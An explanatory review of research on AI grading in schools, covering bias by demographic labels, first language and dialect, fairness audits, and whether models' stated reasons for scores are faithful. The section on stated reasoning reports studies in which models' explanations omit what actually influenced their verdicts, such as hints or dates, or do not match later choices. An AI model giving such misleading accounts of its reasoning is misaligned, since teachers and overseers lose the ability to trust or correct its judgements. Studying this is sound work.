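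Labels may change scores as well as comments. Hardy (2026), in *Autoscoring Anticlimax*, gave ChatGPT the same third-grader's essay twice, describing the student as "White" once and "Black" once. The essay scored 1 out of 2 with the first label and 0 with the second. However, chatbots often give different answers to the same question. If ChatGPT gave this essay a 0 or a 1 with equal probability whatever the label, a pair of runs would favour the "White" student a quarter of the time. A single pair can't show how often labels change scores, though Hardy notes that a teacher may ask only once.

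### Why kinder feedback can put a student at a disadvantage

Suppose two students hand in the same essay about the Face on Mars. The essay says photographs prove the Face is natural but never explains what they show. One student gets the AI comment, "Say which photograph you mean and what it shows." The other gets, "I love your confidence! Remember to capitalise 'I'." The first student learns how to support a claim, while the second corrects a capital letter and is pleased with the essay. Their second drafts will differ in quality, and the teacher may attribute the difference to ability. Neither student can tell that they were treated unequally, because each sees only their own comments.

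Tan and colleagues cite research in which teachers, especially White teachers, also over-praised minority students' work and held back criticism for fear of appearing racist. Other studies they cite suggest that students may become discouraged when feedback implies that they can't improve.

The harm comes from praise replacing criticism, not from warmth itself. A friendly opening may get a reluctant student to revise at all, and the curt comments that models wrote for "low achievers" are hardly a better example to follow. Tan and colleagues didn't give the feedback to students, so the size of the harm is unknown.

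*Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics* (2025) replaced gendered words in student essays, such as "he" with "she", and found small to medium changes in the models' feedback.

### First languages and English test scores

*Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics* (2025) found that a model could partly infer students' first languages from their essays alone, and that its scoring error for non-native speakers was larger when it correctly identified them as non-native. This doesn't prove that the recognition caused the larger error, since an essay with many traces of another language could be both easier to recognise as non-native and harder to score.

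*Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026) is the largest recent study of scoring differences by first language. Gayed used Gemma 3 27B, an openly available Google model that had received extra training on 480 scored essays from TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers. The model scored 12,100 other TOEFL essays from 2006 and 2007, 1,100 by speakers of each of 11 languages. Trained raters at ETS, which runs the test, had already scored these essays, but the public data gives only a low, medium or high band for each.

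The model's scores fell in the same band as the raters' for 77.8% of essays, with a quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) of 0.702, and were off by two bands for only two essays. But within every band, the model scored writers from European-language backgrounds (German, French, Italian and Spanish) higher than writers from East Asian ones (Japanese, Korean and Chinese). On a scale from 0 to 5, the gap was 0.33 points among medium-band essays, 0.30 among high-band essays and 0.21 among low-band essays.

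German and Japanese speakers show what this does to individual results.

| | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Essays that raters placed in the high band | 61.2% | 17.1% |
| Model and raters agree, all essays | 76.5% | 79.1% |
| Model and raters agree, medium-band essays | 63.6% | 91.9% |
| Model and raters agree, high-band essays | 85.6% | 51.6% |

Overall, the model agreed with the raters slightly more often about Japanese speakers. Yet of the Japanese speakers whose essays the raters placed in the high band, the model placed nearly half in the medium band. The overall figure doesn't show this error, which would matter to a university applicant who needs a high score.

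### Bias or proficiency

The gap could reflect real differences in quality rather than bias. The medium band covers scores of 2.5, 3.0 and 3.5. If more of the German speakers in that band deserved a 3.5 and more of the Japanese speakers a 2.5, an accurate model would give the German speakers higher scores on average. Gayed could not rule this out because the raters' exact scores are not public.

The consistency of the gap doesn't show whether it comes from bias or proficiency either. A group of stronger writers would tend to sit nearer the top of every band, so real differences in proficiency would also produce the same order of languages in all three. Those differences would have to be large, however. If 45% of the European writers in the medium band deserved a 3.5, 35% a 3.0 and 20% a 2.5, and the shares were reversed for the East Asian writers, the averages would be 3.125 and 2.875. That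 gap of 0.25 is still smaller than the 0.33 that Gayed found. Some mixture of proficiency and bias seems most likely.

Gayed's results also make it unlikely that the differences arose because the model gave higher scores to language groups with more essays in its extra training. That training included 56 essays by Korean speakers and 52 by Spanish speakers, but the model scored Korean speakers well below the average for their band and Spanish speakers a little above it. Chinese speakers had the most essays, 83, and the model also scored them below average.

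AI scoring does not always produce a gap between groups. *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026) tested models on essays from a French proficiency test and found no bias by gender, task or the language writers normally use, except for a small bias by language among essays on which the human raters agreed weakly. A model's tendencies may affect scores most on these essays, because the text leaves more room for judgement.

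*Content vs. Form* (2026) examines score gaps between socioeconomic groups. It rewrites essays to change their form, then uses the new scores to estimate how much of a gap comes from content and how much from form. Schools can't use this estimate to decide whether form should count. It should count in an English test, which is meant to measure command of the language, but penalising the same features in a science answer would be a mistake.

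### Marking the content and ignoring the style

Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether a model can ignore writing style when told to. They wrote correct answers to 60 questions, 20 each in mathematics, programming and essay writing. They then rewrote each answer once with grammar errors, once in informal language and once with non-native phrasing. One informal maths answer began "u gotta subtract 5 from both sides". Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B graded all the versions from 1 to 10, and were explicitly told not to penalise grammar, spelling, informal language or non-standard English.

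Style made little difference to scores in mathematics and programming. The largest clear penalty in these subjects was 0.4 points, which Qwen applied to non-native phrasing in mathematics. In essays, both models took points off for every kind of style change.

| Change to the essay | Llama's average penalty | Qwen's average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
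| Grammar errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |

These results are good evidence that one line in a prompt does not guarantee fair marking. They are weaker evidence of how unfair the marking is, because the researchers wrote the answers themselves and an essay's content is hard to separate from its wording. Slang leaves an equation unchanged but may make an argument vaguer. Human graders did not score the rewritten versions separately, so it is unclear whether they would have deducted points too.

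In *Nonstandard English and the Automated Scoring of Open-Ended Math Problems*, Siedahmed, Kodwani and colleagues collected 394 real mathematics answers from an American learning platform that contained features of African American English, such as "They is not the same". They changed one such feature in each answer to standard English and had GPT-4o score both versions from 0 to 4. The average difference was 0.02 points, no more than chance would produce. However, most of the edited answers still contained typos or other non-standard grammar, so the study tested one feature at a time, not the whole dialect.

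A second prompt instructed GPT-4o to treat dialect and standard English alike. Scores rose by 0.34 points for the original answers and 0.26 for the edited ones, and Siedahmed and colleagues take this as a sign that careful prompts can reduce bias. But the second prompt also dropped the requirement for a "complete explanation or justification" from the description of a top score. That change alone could have raised all the scores, so the instruction about dialect may have had very little effect.

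### Science answers by multilingual students

Science is harder to mark than mathematics because students have to explain things in words, and a marker can only infer what they understand from what they write. Having students draw is one way around this. In *Culturally and linguistically "Blind" or Biased?*, Li, Miller and He used an image-recognition program, not a language model, to score multilingual primary pupils' hand-drawn scientific models. Its agreement with experienced teachers, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.326. The program favoured middling scores, whereas teachers used more of the scale, so it would tend to mark down the pupils whose drawings showed the most understanding. The sample was small, and the published summary doesn't compare these pupils with pupils who speak one language, so it can't show that multilingual pupils fared worse.

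*Artificial Intelligence Bias on English Language Learners* (2025) compared AI scores for English learners and other students, using written answers to 21 science questions. It tested versions of BERT, an older and smaller kind of language model, trained on answers from English learners only, from other students only, and from two mixtures of both. With enough training data, the models added no bias beyond the score gap already present in human marking. This result may not apply to schools that only prompt a general chatbot, because the chatbot isn't trained on their students' answers.

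The newest evidence, from *AI-based scoring systematically underestimates conceptual understanding of linguistically weak students' explanations* (Feser and Tschisgale, 2026), is less reassuring. The study used 116 answers by ninth-graders in Hamburg, who had to explain why an astronaut whose radio has failed can't hear another shout until their helmets touch. An expert scored each answer from 0 to 2 for understanding and, separately, from 0 to 4 for the quality of its vocabulary and sentences, ignoring spelling. A student might write, "There is nothing there so it can't go, but with the helmets it can," which contains much of the right idea without the words "sound", "vacuum" or "medium".

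Feser and Tschisgale compared the expert's scores for understanding with those of nine purpose-trained systems and two language models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini. All eleven were more likely to score understanding too low when an answer's language was weaker. Each point lost on language multiplied the odds of too low a score by between 1.3 and 3.9. Leaving aside answers that the systems scored too high, this would raise a 10% chance of too low a score to between about 13% and 30%. Better language did not consistently lead to scores that were too high, so the systems mostly erred by scoring understanding too low. GPT-4.1 was the harshest, with 23.0% of its scores too low and 4.5% too high.

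The effect was statistically significant in five of the eleven systems. All eleven scored the same 116 answers, so their agreement on its direction is weaker evidence than agreement among eleven separate studies. The three-point scale raises the same problem as the TOEFL bands, because among answers that got a 1 for understanding, those with weaker language may also have shown slightly weaker physics. Even so, the bias fits what researchers have found in human teachers. Feser and Tschisgale conclude that the difficulty lies in the task itself, since any marker has to judge understanding through language. Students still learning the language they are taught in are most at risk from this bias.

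### How to audit a rater for fairness

Raters are usually tested on how often they agree with experts, which can hide a constant penalty for one group. Suppose a model scores 1,000 essays, 50 of them by multilingual students. It scores each of those 50 exactly one point lower than the expert does. On the other 950, it matches the expert 96% of the time, and when it errs, it is one point too high as often as one point too low.

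| Group | Essays | Scores that match the expert's | Average difference from the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual students | 50 | 0 (0%) | −1.00 |
| Other students | 950 | 912 (96%) | 0.00 |
| All students | 1,000 | 912 (91.2%) | −0.05 |

Overall agreement is above 91%. If the scores have a standard deviation of about one point, QWK is roughly 0.96. A supplier could truthfully advertise both figures even though every multilingual student has lost a point.

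In this example, breaking the results down by group reveals the penalty. But comparing only agreement rates between groups would have missed the problem in Gayed's data, where Japanese speakers had the higher agreement rate. Auditors should therefore also check the direction of the errors and compare students who received the same score from the experts. The French study used three such measures: the accuracy of the scores, the difference between the model's scores and the raters', and the same difference after allowing for proficiency.

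Such an audit needs enough students in each group. If a model's scores typically differ from an expert's by about 0.7 points, an auditor would need around 43 expert-scored essays from a group to have an 80% chance of detecting a consistent penalty of 0.3 points. One class rarely has that many English learners, so a district or supplier would need to run the audit.

An auditor can also use matched essays to test whether a label or writing style changes the AI's score or comments. The auditor submits the same text with different labels, or two versions that differ only in style. Because the quality of the work is the same by design, any consistent difference comes from the label or the style. The auditor should run each version several times to avoid mistaking chance for bias, which could happen with Hardy's single pair. It is also hard to change the style without changing the content. One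 student in Siedahmed and colleagues' data wrote that "no one can't pay no more than 12$ dollars", apparently meaning that nobody can pay more than $12. The standard English version was "any one can pay more than 12$", which means the opposite.

Human scores are an imperfect standard for checking whether AI scores are biased. If teachers give English learners 0.4 points less on average and a model does the same, the model has not added to the gap. But part of the teachers' gap may be bias, and a model trained on their scores would reproduce that bias and pass the audit. An auditor can run the matched-essay test on teachers too, or have raters who know the students' first language score a sample without seeing the other marks. WestEd's *machines imitating humans scoring systems and the risk of bias* recommends addressing bias earlier, by writing rubrics that recognise the different ways students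 from different backgrounds express correct answers, and by training human scorers on sample papers from all groups.

### Whether hiding student attributes solves the problem

Leaving labels out of the prompt removes much of the problem with feedback. When Tan and colleagues replaced the labels with names such as Lakisha or Juan, the effects were smaller and less consistent. The students' true characteristics often had about a tenth of the effect of an explicit label. A teacher can send labels unintentionally if the school connects a feedback tool to student records.

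However, hiding attributes does not make scores fair. The studies of TOEFL essays, writing style and the astronauts found gaps without using any labels.

Withholding information about students from an AI can make its feedback worse. A student with a learning disability may need shorter comments, and an English learner may need an explanation of what a clause is. Tan and colleagues argue that adapting feedback to students may be better than "blindness" to their differences, as long as the approach is explicit and someone is accountable for it. Most platforms don't disclose how they prompt their models, so teachers can't judge the approach.

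One way to adapt feedback without labelling a student is to describe the help they need. Instead of "The student has an English language learner designation", a teacher could write, "Use short sentences, explain grammar terms, and comment on the two weakest points in the argument." The student then gets comments they can use, and the feedback still addresses their argument. This works for attributes that tell a teacher what to do differently. A student's race doesn't, and when given it, the models relied on stereotypes about family and leadership. Some teachers do want feedback that responds to students' cultures, but when a student has written about their own experience, that writing is a better basis for feedback than a label.

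Choosing what a student should work on next is harder, because equal treatment is not always the aim. A beginner who gets ten comments on reasoning may take in none of them. A teacher who knows the student can decide to postpone the counterargument until next month, which is very different from a model omitting it because of one word in the prompt.

The case for hiding attributes is stronger for scores, since the same essay should get the same mark whoever wrote it. But hiding them makes a known bias harder to correct. Gayed suggests that developers could adjust for the first-language gap if it proves to be bias. Adding 0.3 points to every Korean speaker's score would require giving the system each writer's first language, and two identical essays could then get different scores. If the gap actually reflected proficiency, the adjustment would introduce a bias.

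Changing how a model is trained can reduce these differences. *Mitigating Bias in Automated Essay Scoring for ESL Learners via Contrastive Learning* (2026) narrowed the gap between native and second-language writers by training a model on pairs of essays of similar quality, one from each group, so that it would treat them alike. The 214 essays that gained most clearly had unusually long sentences for second-language writers, averaging 21.8 words compared with 16.2, so the original model had been marking down some of the more ambitious writing. Training the model too strongly to treat the two groups alike made its scores less accurate.

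Schools need records of student attributes to check AI scores and feedback for bias. For example, a district that doesn't record which students are English learners can't find out whether its AI rater marks them down. Schools can leave this information out of the prompt and use it only to compare results across groups.

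## Whether the reasons given with a score can be checked and believed

An audit needs hundreds of scores, but a teacher deciding whether to use a lesson usually has only one, with a paragraph of reasons. Many such paragraphs point adequately to facts in the lesson but fail to explain how the model arrived at the score. Researchers call a rationale faithful if it states what determined the score, and plausible if it merely convinces a reader.

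### What a rater can disclose

The table runs from the least useful disclosure to the most useful, for a teacher with limited time.

| Disclosure | What it lets a teacher verify | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Score alone | Whether it matches the teacher's own view | Why the two differ, if they do |
| Rationale | Whether its claims fit the lesson, if they are specific | Whether those claims produced the score |
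| Quotations with page numbers | Whether the passages exist and support the claims | Whether the rater missed other passages |
| Rubric and prompt | Whether the rater had the right criterion, scale and information | Whether the model followed them |
| Measured accuracy on similar lessons | How often the rater matches experts | Whether this score is one of the errors |
| Uncertainty | Which scores to check first | Whether the uncertainty figure is itself accurate |

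Quotations help only if they appear where the rater says they do, and SciEval's models often cited the wrong page. The prompt shows what else the model received with the lesson, such as the publisher's name or a note about the class.

An accuracy figure needs a baseline for comparison. Bueno, Bühler and colleagues (2026), in *From Scoring to Explanations*, had nine language models rate the quality of teachers' feedback in 15-minute transcripts of American elementary mathematics lessons. On a scale from 1 to 7, the most accurate model missed the expert's rating by 1.02 points on average. A program that always gave the median rating would have been slightly more accurate, missing by 0.96 points.

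A model's uncertainty is easy to disclose because the model already assigns a probability to each possible score. A 2 with a probability of 51%, against 47% for a 3, is nearly a tie, and a teacher should treat it differently from a 2 with a probability of 95%. *EDIT* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used these probabilities at each step of a model's marking of exam answers to find where it drifted from the right mark. Before showing such figures to teachers, a developer should check that scores given a 90% probability are right about 90% of the time.

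### Two reasons for the same score

Suppose a fifth-grade lesson asks where a puddle goes when it dries, and a rater gives it 2 out of 3 for relevance. Suppose also that the rubric reserves a 3 for lessons that start from a real event and ask students for examples from their own lives. The rater might give this reason:

> The lesson offers engaging and meaningful connections to the real world, though these could be deeper for some learners.

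Or it might give this one:

> Students compare photos of a playground puddle at 9 a.m. and noon (page 3) and explain the change (page 9). No activity asks for examples from their own lives, which a score of 3 requires. A question on page 3 about where they have seen water disappear would add this.

The vague reason would suit almost any lesson and almost any score, so the teacher cannot find anything wrong with it. The teacher can check what the specific one says about pages 3 and 9 in a minute. Its claim that no activity asks for students' own examples takes longer to check, because the teacher has to look through the whole lesson. If page 11 has a homework task in which students ask their families how they dry clothes, the rater has overlooked it, and by its own rule the lesson deserves a 3.

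Even if every claim in the explanation is correct, those claims may not be why the rater gave a 2. It might give most lessons a 2 and then write reasons to fit. This hardly matters to a teacher who wants to know what to add to page 3, but a publisher that revises a unit to earn a better rating could fix the stated fault and get the same score.

### How a reason can come apart from its score

A model that has just written a score of 2 is likely to continue with the words reviewers use to justify a 2. It does not look up a record of the calculations that led to that score. Asking for the reasons first, as Oak does, only partly solves this, because one score may already be more likely than the others when the model starts writing.

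*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on models' explanations of themselves, considers it unlikely that they come from genuine introspection. It adds that a model's tendencies to please the user, invent facts or follow a bias can produce coherent but misleading reasons. If scores and reasons are only loosely connected, that would also help to explain why He and colleagues' experts could accept Claude's rationales but reject its scores.

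Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, found that the reasons models gave for their verdicts left out things that had influenced them. Six models chose the better of two answers to a factual question, or of two short pieces of creative writing, and gave a brief reason. The researchers attached an invented label to each text, such as "written recently (in 2025)" or "written a long time ago (in 1950)", then swapped the labels and asked again. GPT-4o chose a factual answer 30 percentage points more often with the recent date than with the old one, but its reasons never mentioned the date. When Claude 3 Haiku judged creative writing, the difference was 71 points, and its reasons never mentioned the date either.

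Some models mentioned labels in their reasons, but this didn't make the reasons reliable. Qwen3 235B mentioned the date in 57% of its reasons on factual questions, and the date did affect its choices. It also mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46% of them, although that label had almost no consistent effect on which answer it chose. A rationale can therefore omit a label that affected the choice or cite one that didn't. Gender labels barely changed any model's choices. All six models are old, and none of the texts were lessons, but a rater given a unit's cover page also gets a date and a publisher's name.

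Comparing a model's reasons with a human's does not show whether the model's reasons are faithful. *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters* (Hua, Jiao and Song, 2025) measured how similar the two are in meaning. This helps explain why scores differ, but a model that has learned to write like a human rater would do well whether or not its reasons were faithful.

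### Changing one thing at a time

A better test changes one feature of the text and checks whether the score and the reason change with it. For the puddle lesson, the publisher could add the missing question to page 3 and submit the lesson again. If the rater gave a 2 in nine runs out of ten before the change and gives a 3 in eight out of ten after it, the stated reason probably affected the score. Each version needs several runs because, as *From Plausible to Actionable* points out, identical input can produce different answers and explanations. The publisher should also try adding a question of the same length about safety goggles instead. If the relevance score rises just as much, the rater is rewarding extra questions of any kind.

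In *Beyond Agreement* (2024, not the 2025 paper of the same name), Wang, Hu and Zhao applied this kind of test to essay scoring. They corrected errors in essays, added new ones, simplified or enriched the language, and shuffled the sentences. Older purpose-trained models responded to changes in spelling and vocabulary but had difficulty detecting when shuffling made an essay incoherent. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 responded to all of these changes, and their written feedback reflected them. Yet without extra training or examples, they agreed less closely with human scores than the older models did. Close agreement with experts is therefore poor evidence that a rater is judging the qualities in the rubric.

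Wu and colleagues, who include researchers at the English exam board AQA, edited the mark scheme instead of the student's answer, which let them calculate exactly how each mark should change. Suppose a new scheme should raise an answer's mark by two points and the model raises it by half a point. The model has made 25% of the correct change, so it is off by 75%.

Researchers tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on answers to school biology questions. When they shifted the boundaries of the mark bands, the changes in its marks were off by 9% on average, excluding answers it gave no marks. When they rescaled the number of points available, the changes were off by 73%, which their training method reduced to 50%. The model's marks seem to have depended partly on a fixed number of points for such answers, regardless of the scheme. If so, any rationale that justified those marks by the new scheme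 would have been unfaithful. Larger models may follow a scheme better, and any exam board could repeat this test on the model it plans to use.

Researchers can also test a model's reasons by deleting the evidence it cites and checking whether its rating changes. Bueno and colleagues asked each language model to pick the ten sentences that most influenced its rating of a transcript, then deleted these one by one and had the same model rate what was left. The rating from Qwen3 235B moved by about 0.39 points over the ten deletions. The rating from Mistral Small, the most accurate of the nine models, moved by about 0.03, compared with 0.02 when the researchers deleted random sentences. These averages may understate the sentences' influence, because rises and falls in the rating partly cancel out. Deleting sentences also leaves a broken conversation, which may itself confuse the model. Still,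 a teacher who read Mistral Small's ten sentences would have learned very little about its rating.

### Inside the scorer

In *Inside the Scorer*, Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026) looked for the rubric in models' activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer of a model produces as it processes a text. They used 25 open models and 75 pieces of writing that trained raters had already scored, taken from BESTEP, an English test for university students in Taiwan. Researchers can both record and alter activations.

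Huang and colleagues first tried to predict the human score from the activations. At the best layer for each model, their predictions accounted for 77% of the variation in scores for full essays, 63% for emails and 43% for short answers. The models therefore contained a lot of information about quality, at least for longer texts.

They then looked for separate criteria in the activations. Starting from 26 good responses, they had a language model spoil one quality at a time, such as grammar or cohesion, and two trained graders identified the spoiled quality in all 104 versions. The average difference in activations between the good and spoiled versions gives a "direction" for each criterion. The directions for different criteria were partly distinct in the emails and essays, but not in the short answers.

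In the last step, Huang and colleagues used what they call steering, adding a direction to the model's activations while it was scoring. If a model judges grammar separately, adding the grammar direction should raise the score of a text with bad grammar more than adding the vocabulary direction would. Adding the matching direction raised the score by 0.17 to 0.36 points for five of the six criteria, but a mismatched direction worked almost as well. The matching direction's advantage averaged 0.007 points, or about 2% of the effect. Adding the direction for relevance of the argument, which was among the most distinct, had no detectable effect on the score.

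Huang and colleagues conclude that the models have one shared control that can be adjusted in several ways. Such a model might give separate reasons about grammar, vocabulary and cohesion even though a single general impression had moved the score. Human raters show a similar pattern, called the halo effect, when their overall impression influences their separate marks. The 75 texts had only overall scores, so the researchers could not tell whether the models had learned this pattern from people.

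The finding is limited by the models tested, which had at most about 10 billion parameters and no training to follow instructions. Their scores agreed only modestly with human scores (median correlation 0.41), but the seven models that agreed best showed the same pattern. The matching advantage rose to about 8% for the quarter of directions that the researchers could measure most reliably.

The steering test measured only one overall score. A rater that judged each criterion separately and added up the results would also give a higher total when steered on vocabulary, unless the vocabulary already had full marks. The result is therefore stronger evidence against treating each criterion as a separate way to change the total than against the models judging the criteria separately. Steering a model while it gives a separate score for each criterion would give clearer evidence.

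### Stated reasoning outside schools

Most research on faithfulness concerns general questions, but it includes newer models than the studies of school materials. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites an experiment in which models received hints that changed their answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The unfaithful explanations were longer than the faithful ones, so a teacher cannot assume that a detailed explanation is an honest one.

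*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested whether removing single steps from the written reasoning of 16 models changed their answers. For general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, the answer changed less than 18% of the time, and the study calls their reasoning decorative. OpenAI's o4-mini, which had extra training in reasoning, needed 74% to 88% of its steps on five of six tasks but only 24% on medical questions. "Decorative" is a little harsh, since written reasoning can be accurate even when the question is easy enough for the model to answer without it. But the results do mean that reading the steps is a poor way to find out what the answer depended on.

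The best evidence in favour of models' explanations comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They argue that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do next. In one task, a model judges from a short description whether a patient has heart disease. A second model then predicts the first one's verdict on a slightly different patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The measure is

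gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the second model is right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, the gain is 0.06 / 0.20, meaning the explanation removed 30% of the wrong predictions. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%.

Much of this gain does not depend on a model's knowledge of itself. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a model from a different family, such as GPT-5 or Claude 4.5, that had given the same answer. The gain fell only from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family, and by 1.7 to 3 percentage points for the other families. Any sensible explanation of an answer helps an observer predict the next one, and the model's own explanation helps slightly more. A teacher could learn a fair amount about a rater from a good rationale,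 even if it were partly guesswork.

Between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five of the predicting models. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men, and its explanation was that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved, though the numbers were still equal. The gain in prediction from the explanations was only 6% on moral dilemmas, compared with 43% on diabetes cases. Rating a lesson involves values as well as facts, so the reasons given for a score may be less informative than the average gain suggests. A publisher can run the same check on an AI rater by using its reasons for one unit's scores to predict its scores for a similar unit.

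### A rater that gives no reasons

In *The black box of AI assessment* (April 2026), Christodoulou and Wheadon base their argument on results rather than explanations. They run No More Marking, a British company that assesses pupils' writing by comparative judgement. Judges choose the better of two pieces of writing, and a statistical model turns many such choices into a scale. AI models now make most of these choices.

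Given a pair of pieces, two humans choose the same one about 85% of the time, while the AI and a human do so 82% to 83% of the time. Random choices would agree half the time, so these figures correspond to a Cohen's kappa of 0.70 and about 0.65. The AI's scores also rise with pupils' age, following the growth curve found in earlier research. When Christodoulou reviewed the largest disagreements, most arose because people had pressed the wrong button or been misled by bad handwriting.

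This is good evidence that the AI and the human judges usually prefer the same writing, but weaker evidence about why. Christodoulou and Wheadon warn that an AI could be perfectly reliable while measuring only essay length, not quality. Older pupils generally write more, so scores based on length would also rise with age. Padding essays without improving them would test this directly. Christodoulou has looked for ways to trick the judges and found none, but her search was informal and her company sells the system. The company says it still has work to do on deliberate attacks and unusual responses.

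They also raise a fair objection to the demand for explanations, since human markers may be black boxes too. A marker who is sure that the structure earned the grade may have been swayed by neat handwriting. No More Marking's answer is to have humans make 10% of the judgements, so that every piece of writing still gets two human readings. England's exam regulator, Ofqual, also insists on human involvement, and using AI as the only marker of a student's work does not comply with its rules. Ofqual's *Principles of AI use in marking*, published in January 2026, describes current models as black boxes even to experts.

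Comparative judgement suits a school that wants to know how its pupils' writing compares with others', but it does not help a teacher decide what to change on a particular page.

### Explaining afterwards or building readable steps

If a model's own explanation of its score is unreliable, a developer can use a separate program to work out what drove the score. SHAP, a widely used method, estimates how much each sentence contributed by comparing scores with and without it, in many combinations with the other sentences. Bueno and colleagues applied SHAP to eight smaller models they had trained to rate feedback, and concluded that it gives more faithful explanations than language models do.

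Their own figures only partly support this. Deleting the sentences chosen to explain a model's own rating shifted that rating by an average of 0.018 points per deletion for the eight models with SHAP and 0.017 for the nine language models. Stronger evidence is that deleting the sentences SHAP chose also affected the language models, whose ratings often jumped after the first deletion, while deleting the sentences the language models chose had little effect on the trained models. For a given transcript, the two methods shared only one or two of their ten sentences.

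Methods like SHAP also give conflicting explanations. Swamy (2025), in *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education*, studied models of student behaviour in 26 online courses with more than 100,000 students. Five methods gave systematically different explanations for the same student and model. If one attributes a predicted failure to missed quizzes and another to unwatched videos, a tutor cannot tell which to act on. Expert educators could not resolve the conflict, because they disagreed about which explanations to trust.

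Swamy therefore recommends models that are interpretable by design. One of them, InterpretCC, uses only a small selection of the available information for each student, and that selection serves as the explanation. It predicts about as well as less interpretable models. This worked for records of student activity, in which each item already has a clear meaning. Lesson plans are harder because someone first has to turn their prose into such items.

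The Duolingo English Test divides writing ability into parts and measures each one separately, as Huang and colleagues describe. A language model can contribute to one part but cannot otherwise affect the total. Duolingo warns in its report that scoring directly with a deep learning model "cedes both control and verifiability".

A developer could build a relevance rater for the puddle lesson along the same lines. The language model would answer yes or no to whether the lesson starts from a real event, whether students explain that event, and whether they give examples from their own lives, citing a page for each answer. A fixed rule, printed beside the score, would then count the yeses to give a score from 0 to 3. The explanation of how the answers became a score would be faithful because the rule alone would turn them into the score. If the model missed the homework on page 11, the teacher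 could change one answer from no to yes and see the score become a 3.

It would still be unclear how the model reached its three answers, though each would be small enough to check. Fixed rules are also crude, because a single token question about students' lives would earn a yes, and publishers would soon learn to add one. Judgements about a whole unit, such as whether its ideas build on one another, do not divide easily into yes-or-no questions, and a checklist for them would give precise scores for the wrong things. For those criteria, a cautious developer would show a reviewer the relevant passages and leave the score to them.

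## How teachers review, change and reject AI judgements

A teacher who spots a fault in an AI's reasons also needs a way to act on it. Teachers can choose the model's criteria before it runs, edit or overrule its scores afterwards, and step in later if a student challenges a grade. But an experiment with more than 1,300 teachers suggests that many correct only part of the error in a wrong score, even when they can overrule it.

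### Choosing the criteria and the strictness

*Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports on 19 teachers in Washington state who set assessments on a platform called Colleague AI. Each teacher decided what to assess, whether to use a rubric drafted by the AI, and whether students could see AI feedback and resubmit. Of the 13 teachers who returned surveys, over 60% could use the AI's rubric, mostly after minor changes, while about a quarter never tried it and 7% found it unusable. None reported making major changes. This may be because the drafts were good, or because teachers edited them without asking whether they would have chosen the same criteria.

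Teachers can also choose how strict the model should be, which can change scores substantially. In *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading*, Sapkota and Murshed (2026) had six model configurations grade 28 students' answers to a seven-question university exam. A strict prompt demanded explicit evidence and complete justification, while a generous one gave credit for valid ideas expressed imperfectly. With the generous prompt, every configuration's scores were closer to the human graders' scores. The average error in the total score fell from 15.96 to 11.25 points for ChatGPT 5.5 Thinking and from 12.66 to 8.00 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

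However, Gemini's ranking of the students got worse, as the correlation between its totals and the human totals fell from 0.58 to 0.34. A teacher who adjusts a prompt until the average looks right could therefore make the order of students less accurate. Sapkota and Murshed also wrote the generous prompt after seeing that the strict one was too harsh, so another exam might not show the same gain.

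### Tools that answer students directly

Some tools send their output to a teacher, who decides what the student sees. The University of Michigan's *AI helps instructors give better feedback but can’t replace them* describes one such tool, FeedbackWriter, which drafts comments on essays. Teaching assistants can accept or reject its judgements, edit its comments or write their own. The university tested it in a randomised study with 354 economics students and 11 teaching assistants, and concluded that the tool helped the assistants give better feedback.

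Other tools answer students immediately, which is their main attraction, but no teacher can catch a mistake first. Orgill, Rice and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders*, cite an earlier experiment in which students learned less when the grader marked their wrong answers as right, since they had little reason to suspect it. When the grader marked right answers as wrong, only some students learned less. Students are thus less likely to report the more harmful kind of error.

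Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2025), in *Don't Forget the Teachers*, interviewed 23 American educators and six educational software providers between November 2023 and February 2024. Many of the educators had seen models invent facts, but they felt they could cope when they could check the output before students saw it. They worried most about students using the tools unsupervised. One teacher, who apologises to a class after making a mistake, said that with a computer program "I can't correct that either."

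On Colleague AI, teachers chose whether to review the AI's feedback before students saw it, and students could start the grading themselves. A school that buys a product with "teacher oversight" should therefore ask who reads the output first.

### When teachers see an AI score first

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested whether teachers correct a wrong score. The researchers showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise that already had a score of 5 out of 10. For about half the teachers, four of the five answers were correct, so the work deserved an 8 and the 5 was too harsh. For the others, only one answer was correct, so the work deserved a 2 and the 5 was too generous. Teachers also saw a list of which answers were correct, so the right score was easy to work out. The researchers attributed the 5 at random to a colleague or an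 AI, then asked each teacher to give their own score.

The outcome was how far the teacher's score was from the correct one. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be 3 points off, and one who corrected it fully would be 0 points off.

| | The 5 was too harsh | The 5 was too generous |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance, score from a "colleague" | 1.38 | 1.93 |
| Average distance, score from an "AI" | 1.58 | 1.81 |
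| Effect of the AI label after adjustment | +0.30 | −0.11 |
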